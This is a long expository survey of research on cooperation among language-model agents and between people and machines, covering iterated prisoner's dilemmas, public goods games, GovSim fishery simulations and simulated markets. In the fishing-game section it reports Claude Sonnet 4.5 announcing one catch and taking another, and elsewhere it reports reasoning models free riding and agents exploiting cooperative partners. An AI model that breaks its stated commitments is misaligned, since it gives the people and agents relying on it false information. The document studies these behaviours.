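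This seems to conflict with Claude's cooperation in the last round of Affonso's games, since a known last round offers the same choice as a single-round game. But the last round follows nine others, often cooperative ones, and the example instructions Affonso gives don't set a goal. Telling a model to maximize its own points may in itself make it much less willing to cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways and tested which changes would get selfish models to cooperate. They used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games: a three-player public goods game, an investment game that depends on trust, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players can gain by undercutting the other's price. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing.

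- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see what the new partner did before. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: a player can let a mediator choose its move, and everybody knows the mediator's rule in advance.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

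A simple mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects for a player whose partner doesn't. If the partner uses the mediator, a player gets 2 by using it and 1 by defecting without it. If the partner doesn't, using the mediator is the same as defecting. So using the mediator is never worse than defecting, and a player who uses it can't be exploited.

A contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. This makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does, as would any transfer of more than 1 point.

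Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four changes can in principle sustain cooperation among selfish players, but in practice the results varied widely. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, scaled so that 0 is what the players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens if users keep switching to the models that score best.

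| Rules | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | — |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | — |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repeated play with the same partner encouraged cooperation far better than information about a new partner's past behavior. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record yet, and they defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners that had defected. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of their explanations. A player who sees that a new partner defected last time has to work out whether that partner was exploiting somebody or punishing a defector. Extra information about earlier partners should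 have helped, but it made the results worse.

Small, older models don't always respond to changing partners this way. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 cooperated in all 100 rounds, whether it had one partner throughout or was told that its partners would change. Microsoft's Phi cooperated 50 percent of the time with changing partners and 28 percent with a single partner. These results are only suggestive, because each figure comes from a single run of 100 rounds and the models were instructed to play as people with a limited ability to calculate.

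Mediators and contracts depend on someone proposing good rules. The models wrote their own proposals and voted on them. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval in 70 to 90 percent of votes. Contracts did better than mediators at first, largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use a mediator even when it was the better choice. Contracts could also divide the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, more than full cooperation would yield, while Claude averaged 0.56. These contracts were binding, unlike the announcements agents made and broke in other experiments, so a user who wanted the same benefits outside the laboratory would need somebody to enforce them.

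The gains in the last column came from scores the models had already earned against each other, and no new player entered. GPT-4o and Qwen did poorly and largely disappeared, leaving models that cooperated well together. A new model designed to exploit them might have changed the outcome.

Varying the chance of another round, w, between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to play in repeated games. With these payoffs, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate whenever w is at least 0.5, so all these values favored cooperation. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's study, Gemini changed its play dramatically only when w fell to 0.25, well below the threshold for their payoffs.

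### How much the wording matters

A classic program plays the same strategy whatever the organizer writes in the rules, but a language model may not. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds, 30 times under each set of instructions. The instructions gave each model a persona, a description of the sort of player it should be, and presented the same persona in plain, descriptive or tabular form. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the plain version and 23.0 percent with the descriptive version.

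They also varied the story told about the game and how they presented the history of play. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Story about the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

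The persona's wording had a larger effect when models played each other. For GPT-5.2, switching from the plain version to the descriptive one changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies and by 75 against another copy of itself. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek did not. Reciprocity is the likely reason. If a new wording makes one player defect a little more, its partner retaliates, and a small difference can grow into repeated mutual defection. This cannot happen against a player who always cooperates or always defects.

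Tournaments that give models no persona avoid the largest of these effects, but the wording of their prompts can still change the results. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with each other 88 percent of the time under neutral instructions and 0.6 percent under aggressive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other 41 percent of the time, so the effect of the same instruction varies by model. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), an earlier model, GPT-4, sometimes cooperated in a one-time game when the story was about friendship, reasoning that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship.

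Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change how the strategies compare, but it may change how a model plays. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tests models at ten payoff scales and in five languages. It argues that a cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs can't show whether the result reflects a stable trait of the model or an effect of the numbers or the wording. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Memory Curse* that longer histories make models less willing to cooperate, though one model they tested, GPT-OSS-120B, earned exactly the same total in the prisoner's dilemma whether it saw one past round or 80.

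The four probabilities measured for a model depend on its instructions and the opponents it met, so it is misleading to treat them as the model's strategy in the way that (1, 0, 1, 0) is tit for tat. A tournament can rank models under one set of conditions, but the ranking may not hold when a user gives the same models other instructions.

### Do the models remember Axelrod?

Textbooks and articles have described Axelrod's tournaments for more than forty years, and language models have been trained on many of them. A model that cooperates and retaliates could be repeating advice about tit for tat instead of working out what to do.

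Payne and Alloui-Cros think recall can't explain their results, because no published work described how other language models would play, and the random endings and random players made the best strategy hard to look up. They also asked the models to briefly explain every move, and had two other language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in about 95 percent of its explanations and OpenAI's model in about 76 percent. When the chance of ending was 25 percent, Gemini cooperated 62.5 percent of the time if it mentioned the length and 81.6 percent if it didn't.

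Such a link would be expected if the reasoning affected the choice, but a model might also choose first and explain afterward. The rule that short games favor defection is also in the textbooks. Two models trained on the same books still played very differently in the 75 percent tournament, so they did not both simply copy one famous strategy, though each may have applied what it had learned in its own way.

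Some experimenters try to keep models from recognizing the game. Affonso labels the moves with neutral letters, and Gao and Raffo call them blue and yellow. A model may still recognize the game from its payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training text.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a small reasoning model from DeepSeek play 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies. They showed it the payoffs and the last ten rounds, but did not tell it the name of the game or the opponent's strategy. After every sentence of its reasoning, they measured which of several listed strategies it considered most likely and which move it favored.

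The model's guess about its opponent usually settled before its choice of move. Against an opponent that always cooperated, it typically identified the strategy 40 percent of the way through its reasoning and then decided to exploit it. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23. Against tit for tat, its guess didn't settle until 88 percent of the way through, and in almost half of the rounds its final guess was wrong. In 94.6 percent of those rounds, it had guessed correctly earlier in its reasoning.

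As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misidentified tit for tat as always defect, and so it kept defecting. Part of this error was unavoidable, because ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either opponent. Cooperating twice would have distinguished them, since tit for tat copies its opponent's previous move, but the model often didn't do this.

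## People playing against machines

Tit for tat scores well by getting its partner to cooperate, so it works only with partners who respond to its moves. A person playing a machine that reciprocates may see no reason to return a favor from software, or may not expect software to retaliate.

People tend to cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial than with another person, which researchers call the "machine penalty". *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, calls the penalty a recurrent finding. It suggests that even when a machine plays a cooperative strategy, people can feel less obliged to reciprocate.

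### Single games

If people treat machines differently in a one-round game, fear of retaliation can't be the reason, because nobody can retaliate. For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine one-round experiments with American online workers. The AI players cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 49 percent of participants cooperated with a person and 36 percent with an AI. They expected cooperation about equally often from both (59 percent from a person and 52 percent from an AI), so mistrust doesn't explain the gap. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 percent cooperated with a person and 54 percent with an AI.

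The gap was larger in a trust game, where the second player knows what the first has done. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second, who chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. Three-quarters of second players chose 70 points each when the first player was a person, but only about a third did when it was an AI.

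Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people simply want to beat machines. They used a game in which defecting against a cooperator halves the defector's payoff but leaves the other player with nothing. Participants cooperated nearly as often with an AI (80 percent) as with a person (86 percent), so they seem to exploit machines to earn more points.

The pattern may not hold in every country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the American ones (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025).

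| Who cooperated | With a person, US | With an AI, US | With a person, Japan | With an AI, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma players | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Second players in the trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |

The Japanese gap in the trust game was too small to rule out chance. Participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

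### Fifty rounds with a program

Repeated play did not close the gap in an experiment that varied what the partner was separately from what people believed it was, even though repetition gives people a selfish reason to cooperate with a machine.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a program. They correctly told about half the participants which kind of partner they had and told the rest the opposite.

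The program, S++, chooses among a set of strategies and keeps a target for its average payoff. The target starts at 3 points a round, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If a strategy falls short of the target, S++ tries others and gradually lowers the target. When playing people, it rewarded cooperation, sometimes forgave lapses and punished long runs of defection.

Participants cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with the program and 41 percent with a person. The gap arose mostly because cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with the program held steady. But participants cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a program, enough to cancel the program's advantage. This belief made no detectable difference in the first round. By the second, people who thought they were playing a program cooperated less, whether their partner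 had just cooperated or defected.

Neither experience nor advice removed the penalty. The researchers told another 190 people that they would do better to treat the program as a person, but these participants behaved much like those who had received no advice. The penalty also reinforced itself, because people defected more against S++ when they recognized it as a program, which lowered its target further and made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

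Whether a player is labeled human or AI may matter less in groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one computer player decided over ten rounds how much to pay into a common pot. The group's behavior predicted people's contributions, but the computer player's label did not. However, players saw only combined results, so nobody could single out the machine to exploit or punish it.

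### Programs that can talk

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) compared 25 algorithms and found that only S++ did well on every measure at every game length. But S++ could only make moves, not send messages, and when it played with a person, the two reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 percent of rounds.

The researchers then built S#, a version of S++ that can send and respond to simple messages from a fixed list. Its messages describe the strategy it is following, and when its partner proposes a plan, it favors strategies that fit the plan. In the final study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

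Pairs of S# programs did better still. Once they had cooperated for two rounds, they rarely stopped, and they usually kept their promises. Many people broke off established cooperation, which almost always cost them points, and a sizable share broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had maintained cooperation and kept their promises as reliably as S# did.

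People also look for signals in a partner's displays of emotion. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, such displays changed how people responded to a generous program but not to an extorter, perhaps because people doubted that the extorter's emotions were genuine.

Crandall and colleagues hid partners' identities from the players, so their study doesn't show whether talking helps a machine when people know they are playing one.

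### Chatting with GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran that test with 234 students in Britain. Each student played seven games, each with a new partner, and every game had a 0.8 chance of continuing after each round. Three groups knew that their partner was a chatbot, GPT-5.2. Players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got 0.

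| Partner | Chat | Participants' cooperation | Most common strategies (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | Always defect and grim trigger, 40% each |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before each game | 84% | Grim trigger, 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | Always cooperate, 40% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% | Tit for tat, 40% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 played much like tit for tat. It cooperated in almost every first round, and when cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first. Against tit for tat with these payoffs, steady cooperation earns an average of 150 points a game and permanent defection 105. The students who always defected therefore gave up about 45 points, or £3.60 in a game that counted for payment. Some seem to have learned this, because the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three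 games to 52 percent in the last three.

One conversation before the game raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that GPT-5.2 was so predictable that the players had little to renegotiate.

They also found no machine penalty once people could talk to the chatbot. But they had no pairs of people playing without chat, so they can't show that there was a penalty without it. The students who chatted with GPT-5.2 were also at a different university from the other two groups. That is unlikely to explain a 35-point difference, but it could explain some of the 8- or 9-point gap between GPT-5.2 and a human partner. That gap nearly disappeared in the last three games.

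The strategy estimates are the most direct evidence on whether people reciprocate with machines. When they could chat before every round, people tended to play tit for tat with a person but to cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2, and the estimated share playing tit for tat with GPT-5.2 was zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks because always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger produce identical moves until somebody defects, and only 16 percent of rounds in that group came after a defection.

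### How provocable a machine should be

Always cooperating seems to be a poor way for a machine to get people to cooperate. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,152 people, only some of whom knew whether their partners were people or machines. Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before each choice. The machines were language models instructed to be selfish, cooperative, or "fair", which meant balancing both sides' interests with a slight preference for their own.

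Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners, whether or not participants knew what their partners were. People cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, which never broke a promise, than with the fair ones, which occasionally did. The fair agents could not have succeeded by retaliating, because they never met the same person twice. Wang and colleagues found that a participant's cooperation was most closely related to how much they thought other participants cooperated. Participants paired with cooperative agents disagreed about whether others would repay such a partner or take advantage of it. The three kinds of agent also wrote different messages, so the experiment doesn't show that breaking a few promises helps.

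How firmly a machine should respond to defection depends partly on why people exploit it. They may feel less guilt about exploiting a machine than a person. Guilt restrains people even when nobody can retaliate, so a machine that doesn't make them feel guilty has to rely more on retaliation than a person would. Tit for tat should still work, since it appeals to self-interest. The American and Japanese results fit this explanation, but participants rated their guilt only after seeing the outcome, and the two countries differ in many other ways.

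People may also expect a machine to put up with being exploited. This expectation can't explain the results of single games, but it could add to the penalty in repeated ones, and would explain why one conversation with GPT-5.2 made such a difference. About 60 percent of the statements in the chats before each game contained a rule for playing, and most of those came from the chatbot. If this explanation is right, the machine should announce its rule and keep to it, but need not play more harshly.

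In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots they knew would use grim trigger. Participants cooperated more in the first round when the game was more likely to continue, so they took the threat into account. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when they faced a profit-maximizing algorithm than one that imitated people.

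The penalty persisted through fifty rounds with S++, which should have been enough for people to learn that it retaliates. S++ switches between strategies, so its retaliation may have been harder to recognize than tit for tat's.

A third possible reason is that people are unsure who gains from a machine's points. If that were the whole explanation, telling them who bears the loss would be enough, and the machine could stay as forgiving as before. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and these participants still exploited it in the trust game. An institution may arouse less sympathy than a particular person. But *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on another study, also describes a drop in trust and cooperation when people knew that an AI was making decisions for someone.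 When they weren't sure whether an AI was involved, they behaved normally.

A machine can also retaliate too much. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected once and then cooperated in every later round, though it became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. People do make mistakes. Some of Duffy and colleagues' participants defected against the robot, which played grim trigger, and then tried to cooperate again. Grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection, whereas a more forgiving strategy would have let them recover.

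The limit on forgiveness can be worked out for Anwar and Georgalos's game. If the machine lets a share q of defections pass, a player who always defects earns 37 points in the first round and an average of 17 + 20q in each later one, of which there are four on average. Defecting doesn't pay when

37 + 4(17 + 20q) ≤ 150, which simplifies to q ≤ 9/16, or about 56 percent.

When GPT-5.2 could chat before every round, it seems to have stayed just inside the limit on the share of defections a player can overlook before exploiting it becomes profitable. Anwar and Georgalos report that participants carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection, but the figure combines both sides' threats, and people wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 in those chats. Most of the unfulfilled threats were therefore the chatbot's. This leniency was safe because defecting against a cooperator gained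 only 7 points. With Axelrod's payoffs and the same chance of another round, the limit is one defection in six, so a person could profit by exploiting a machine that overlooked half of them.

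## Groups and shared resources

When a tit-for-tat player retaliates in a two-player game, the whole loss falls on the partner who defected. With three or more players, some of the loss falls on others. Economists study this problem with the public goods game, in which each group member decides how much to pay into a common pot. The organizer multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including free riders, who paid nothing.

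### How retaliation hits the wrong people

Suppose four players each get 10 points per round, and the organizer doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them. A player who contributes 10 points adds 20 to the pot but gets only 5 of them back. Each player therefore ends the round with 5 more points by keeping the 10 than by contributing them, whatever the others do.

| Players who withhold | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
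|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | — |
| One | 15 | 25 |
| Two | 10 | 20 |
| Three | 5 | 15 |
| All four | — | 10 |

If one player in a group of four withholds, the other three lose 5 points each. If one of them retaliates by withholding in the next round, the original free rider loses 5 points, but so does each of the two remaining contributors, and the retaliator gains 5. To the two contributors, the retaliator looks like a second free rider. In a group of ten, only a ninth of the damage would fall on the original free rider.

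Tit for tat also needs a new definition, because a player can't copy several people who did different things. The strictest version contributes in the first round and afterward only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. It makes a strong threat. A lone free rider among three such players gets 25 points once and 10 a round from then on, so contributing does at least as well when

20/(1 − w) ≥ 25 + 10w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 1/3.

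With the same doubling, this threshold stays below 1/2 however large the group. But under strict reciprocity, a single mistake ends cooperation. If one of four strict reciprocators accidentally withholds, the other three withhold in the next round, while the one who slipped contributes. Every player has then seen somebody withhold, so nobody contributes again. After a mistake, two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns defecting.

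### Why larger groups make it harder

Strict reciprocators also do well only when everyone else in the group is one too. Take a population of strict reciprocators and permanent free riders who meet at random in groups of four, with w at 0.9. Compared with free riding, reciprocating gains 85 points if the other three also reciprocate and loses 5 if any of them doesn't. If x is the share of reciprocators, they come out ahead when

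85x³ > 5(1 − x³), which simplifies to x³ > 1/18, or x above 38 percent.

| Group size | Share of reciprocators needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 89% |

For pairs playing with Axelrod's payoffs, the figure was 6 percent.

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the general result that the range of starting populations from which reciprocity can take over shrinks rapidly as groups grow. They therefore doubted that reciprocity could explain cooperation in large groups. In the talk *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa called this conclusion premature because it rests on all-or-nothing rules like the one above. The results change significantly if players gradually adjust their contributions to match the others' average.

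Gradual adjustment deters free riding much less than strict reciprocity does, so it needs longer games to work. In a group of ten with w at 0.9, a free rider among nine players who match the average ends up with 190 points, against 200 for contributing. Among nine strict reciprocators, the free rider would get 118. Gradual adjustment also doesn't fully repair mistakes. If one of four players who match the average slips once, their contributions settle at 7.5 points each and never return to 10.

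The review *Reciprocity* cites experiments in which people who tried to remember the behavior of ten partners were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. It also cites theoretical work by Bowles and Gintis in which an error rate of 2 percent makes reciprocity unlikely to evolve in groups of four.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated less in a repeated prisoner's dilemma even when the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and a lone cooperator or defector stayed the same. They attribute this to players in larger groups being less sure what the others will do. This fits the arithmetic above, in which w barely matters if one doubtful member is enough to stop everybody from cooperating.

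### A lake with a point of no return

The ten boats in the first section emptied their lake by overfishing. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of the same danger. In one of its three settings, five AI agents fish a lake that also holds 100 tons. The remaining stock doubles after each month's catch, so each agent can safely take 10 tons when the lake is full. But this lake never recovers once the stock falls below 5 tons.

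The table shows what happens if each agent takes 12 tons instead of 10.

| Month | Stock at the start | Catch | Left in the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The group catches 160 tons in three months and then nothing, when it could have caught 600 in a year. The group could still save the lake at the start of month 3, since two months without fishing would refill it. Even if the group left only 6 tons that month, the lake would be full again after four more months without fishing, but if it left 4, the fish would not recover.

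### GovSim's results

The agents in GovSim choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and can discuss it before the next month. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings (a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river) and counted the runs in which the resource lasted twelve months.

GPT-4o lasted the full year most often, in 53.3 percent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7, GPT-4 Turbo at 40, Qwen-110B at 20 and GPT-4 at 6.7. Eight other models in the main comparison never lasted the year, and most of them emptied the resource in the first month.

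Many agents seem to have failed because they didn't work out what their catch would do to the stock. When models chose a catch on their own, without discussion, they picked a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time. Adding one sentence to their instructions, stating the catch above which the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it, lengthened survival by four months on average. Some of these agents apparently took too much without realizing it, whereas a player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma usually knows what it is doing.

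Talking also helped, as the better models overused the resource 22 percent more without it. Most of the conversation was negotiation or sharing information, and only about 1 percent was about excuses or punishment, so the groups mostly relied on agreeing to a limit. A newcomer who had not been part of the agreement could upset it. When the researchers added one to a group of four GPT-4o agents and instructed it to maximize its own profit, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

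These models are now old. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing setting and found the same divide. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 survived every run, while the smaller models emptied the lake within a month or two. The study also mixed DeepSeek-V3 agents, which fish sustainably, with GPT-4o mini agents, which don't.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o mini agents | Average months survived |
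|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o mini cut its catch once the others had explained the problem, but the agents couldn't talk until after the first harvest. With three or more heavy fishers, the fish were usually gone by then.

The story used to describe the game also mattered. When Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a house filling up with trash but kept the mathematics the same, nearly all the models kept the house livable for the full year. Agents in this version also discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing.

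Later studies with newer models don't suggest that greater ability has solved the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes groups of agents that overuse a shared energy supply to their own detriment, and notes earlier findings that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gives reason to doubt that discussion will always help. In its three-player fishing game, the lake collapses if the total catch exceeds 9 fish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once announced that it would take no fish, then took 5 because the others had taken none. Another time it announced 2 and took none, in case the others' figures weren't final. Only the first broken promise was greedy, but both gave the other players unreliable information.

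### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Failing to think ahead can't explain every failure to cooperate, because some models contribute less when they think more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6. Each round, agents could also choose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without those options. The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment on people.

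| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| People | 18.3 | — |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69.3% |

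Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* reports a similar gap in a single round of the four-player game with doubled contributions. The table shows how often each company's models contributed in 100 trials.

| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, with and without "Thinking") | 100 | 2 |
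| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |

They also made GPT-4o reason in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed 33 percent of the time. In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. When two of each played together, o1 earned more than its partners by free riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. Cooperation in these mixed groups fell from about 58 percent to below 50 percent.

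A company's training seems to affect its models' contributions at least as much as reasoning does. Claude barely changed when it reasoned, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom contributed even without reasoning. Among the o3-mini settings, more reasoning effort went with higher contributions. But at high effort the agents averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, because punishment destroyed so much. Withholding also earns the most in a single round, so a model may free ride because it treats the question as a puzzle about points rather than because it is selfish.

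The ten-round result is harder to excuse, because the o1 groups ended up poorer by their own measure. But Li and Shirado told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, and a player who doesn't know whether the game will continue has little reason to invest in it.

### Adding AI players to a group

Christoph Adami, whose earlier work showed that extortion is unstable in evolving populations, has simulated AI agents joining groups of people. The people were represented by programs that evolved by copying successful strategies. Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?* and The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* describe the three policies that Adami and a colleague tried, each in 100 runs of 10,000 generations.

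Agents that always cooperated added their own contributions and changed nothing else. This is because, in the four-player game, an agent that always contributes gives every member 5 extra points, including the free riders. Each member therefore still gets 5 more points by keeping their own 10 than by contributing them.

When players could set how cooperative the agents around them were, they evolved to make the agents contribute while withholding their own contributions. A player with two obedient agents in a group of four gets 20 points without contributing, as much as if everyone had cooperated. According to the university's release, this made the situation worse.

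The third kind of agent copied the player's own behavior, and this did raise cooperation. If one of the other three members mirrors a player, the player's 10 points bring another 10 into the pot, and 10 of the resulting 40 points come back, which is enough to break even. With two mirroring agents, 15 come back and contributing is the selfish choice. More generally, with a multiplier of r, a group of n and m mirroring agents, it pays to contribute when

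r(1 + m)/n > 1.

This is tit for tat without the delay, and it avoids punishing bystanders only because each agent watches one player. An agent can't mirror several group members at once if they behave differently. The model also assumes that agents see and copy behavior perfectly.

Real people may use agents better than the simulated ones did. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that, in a game where the group faced a shared risk, participants cooperated more and groups were more successful when people delegated their decisions to an agent. But those agents played in the person's place, so nobody could contribute through an agent and free ride in person.

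### Punishing one person at a time

In a pair, tit for tat penalizes only the defector. A group can do the same if it finds a penalty that falls only on the defector. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, a member who spends 1 token on punishment takes 3 from the target. A free rider in a group of seven keeps 20 tokens but receives 4.6 fewer from the pot, a net gain of 15.4. If the six others each spend 1 token on punishment, the free rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If only five punish, the free rider loses 15 and still does better than by contributing.

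Punishing is therefore a public good too, and members can free ride on it. People often punish anyway, even in encounters that will never be repeated, as Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) point out in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. Punishing is at least easier to bear than contributing, because punishers give up less as free riders become rare. Participants in the earlier experiment on people used punishment more than reward, whereas GPT-4o and Llama almost never punished.

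Reputation is another way to penalize only the free rider. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that selection can favor helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again. Group members can then keep contributing to the shared pot while refusing to help the free rider in other ways. This requires them to interpret a player's record correctly, which language models did badly when facing new partners in *CoopEval*.

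People can also move away from free riders. In an experiment with 1,024 people, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* found that simple bots raised cooperation from 60.4 to 79.4 percent by changing who was connected to whom. Bots that played tit for tat did less well.

### Eight rules for a market

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared several of these remedies in one simulated market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents, each told to maximize its own gains, each made one of three goods and needed the other two. In any trade, an agent could take the partner's goods and deliver nothing. The agents could always talk to each other. After round 50, the researchers began adding programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of 34 traders. The table gives the honest agents' average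 gains over 200 rounds.

| Rule added to free communication | Honest agents' gains |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out trades for those who ask | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and seek new ones | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and then suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| A public reputation score | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 |
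| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

The market with no added rule did better than four of the seven remedies. Each agent traded in pairs with seven to nine neighbors and could see its history with each of them, so it could stop dealing with a cheat without hurting anyone else. Tit for tat works under these conditions, which a lake or a common pot doesn't provide.

Mediation did best, and it was the only rule under which honest agents gained more in each successive phase as cheats arrived. The mediator was free, and neither trader could cheat if both used it. Contracts worked well in *CoopEval*, but here agents often refused to sign contracts or broke them. Agents made only 2,717 trades under the contract rule, compared with 12,563 with no added rule.

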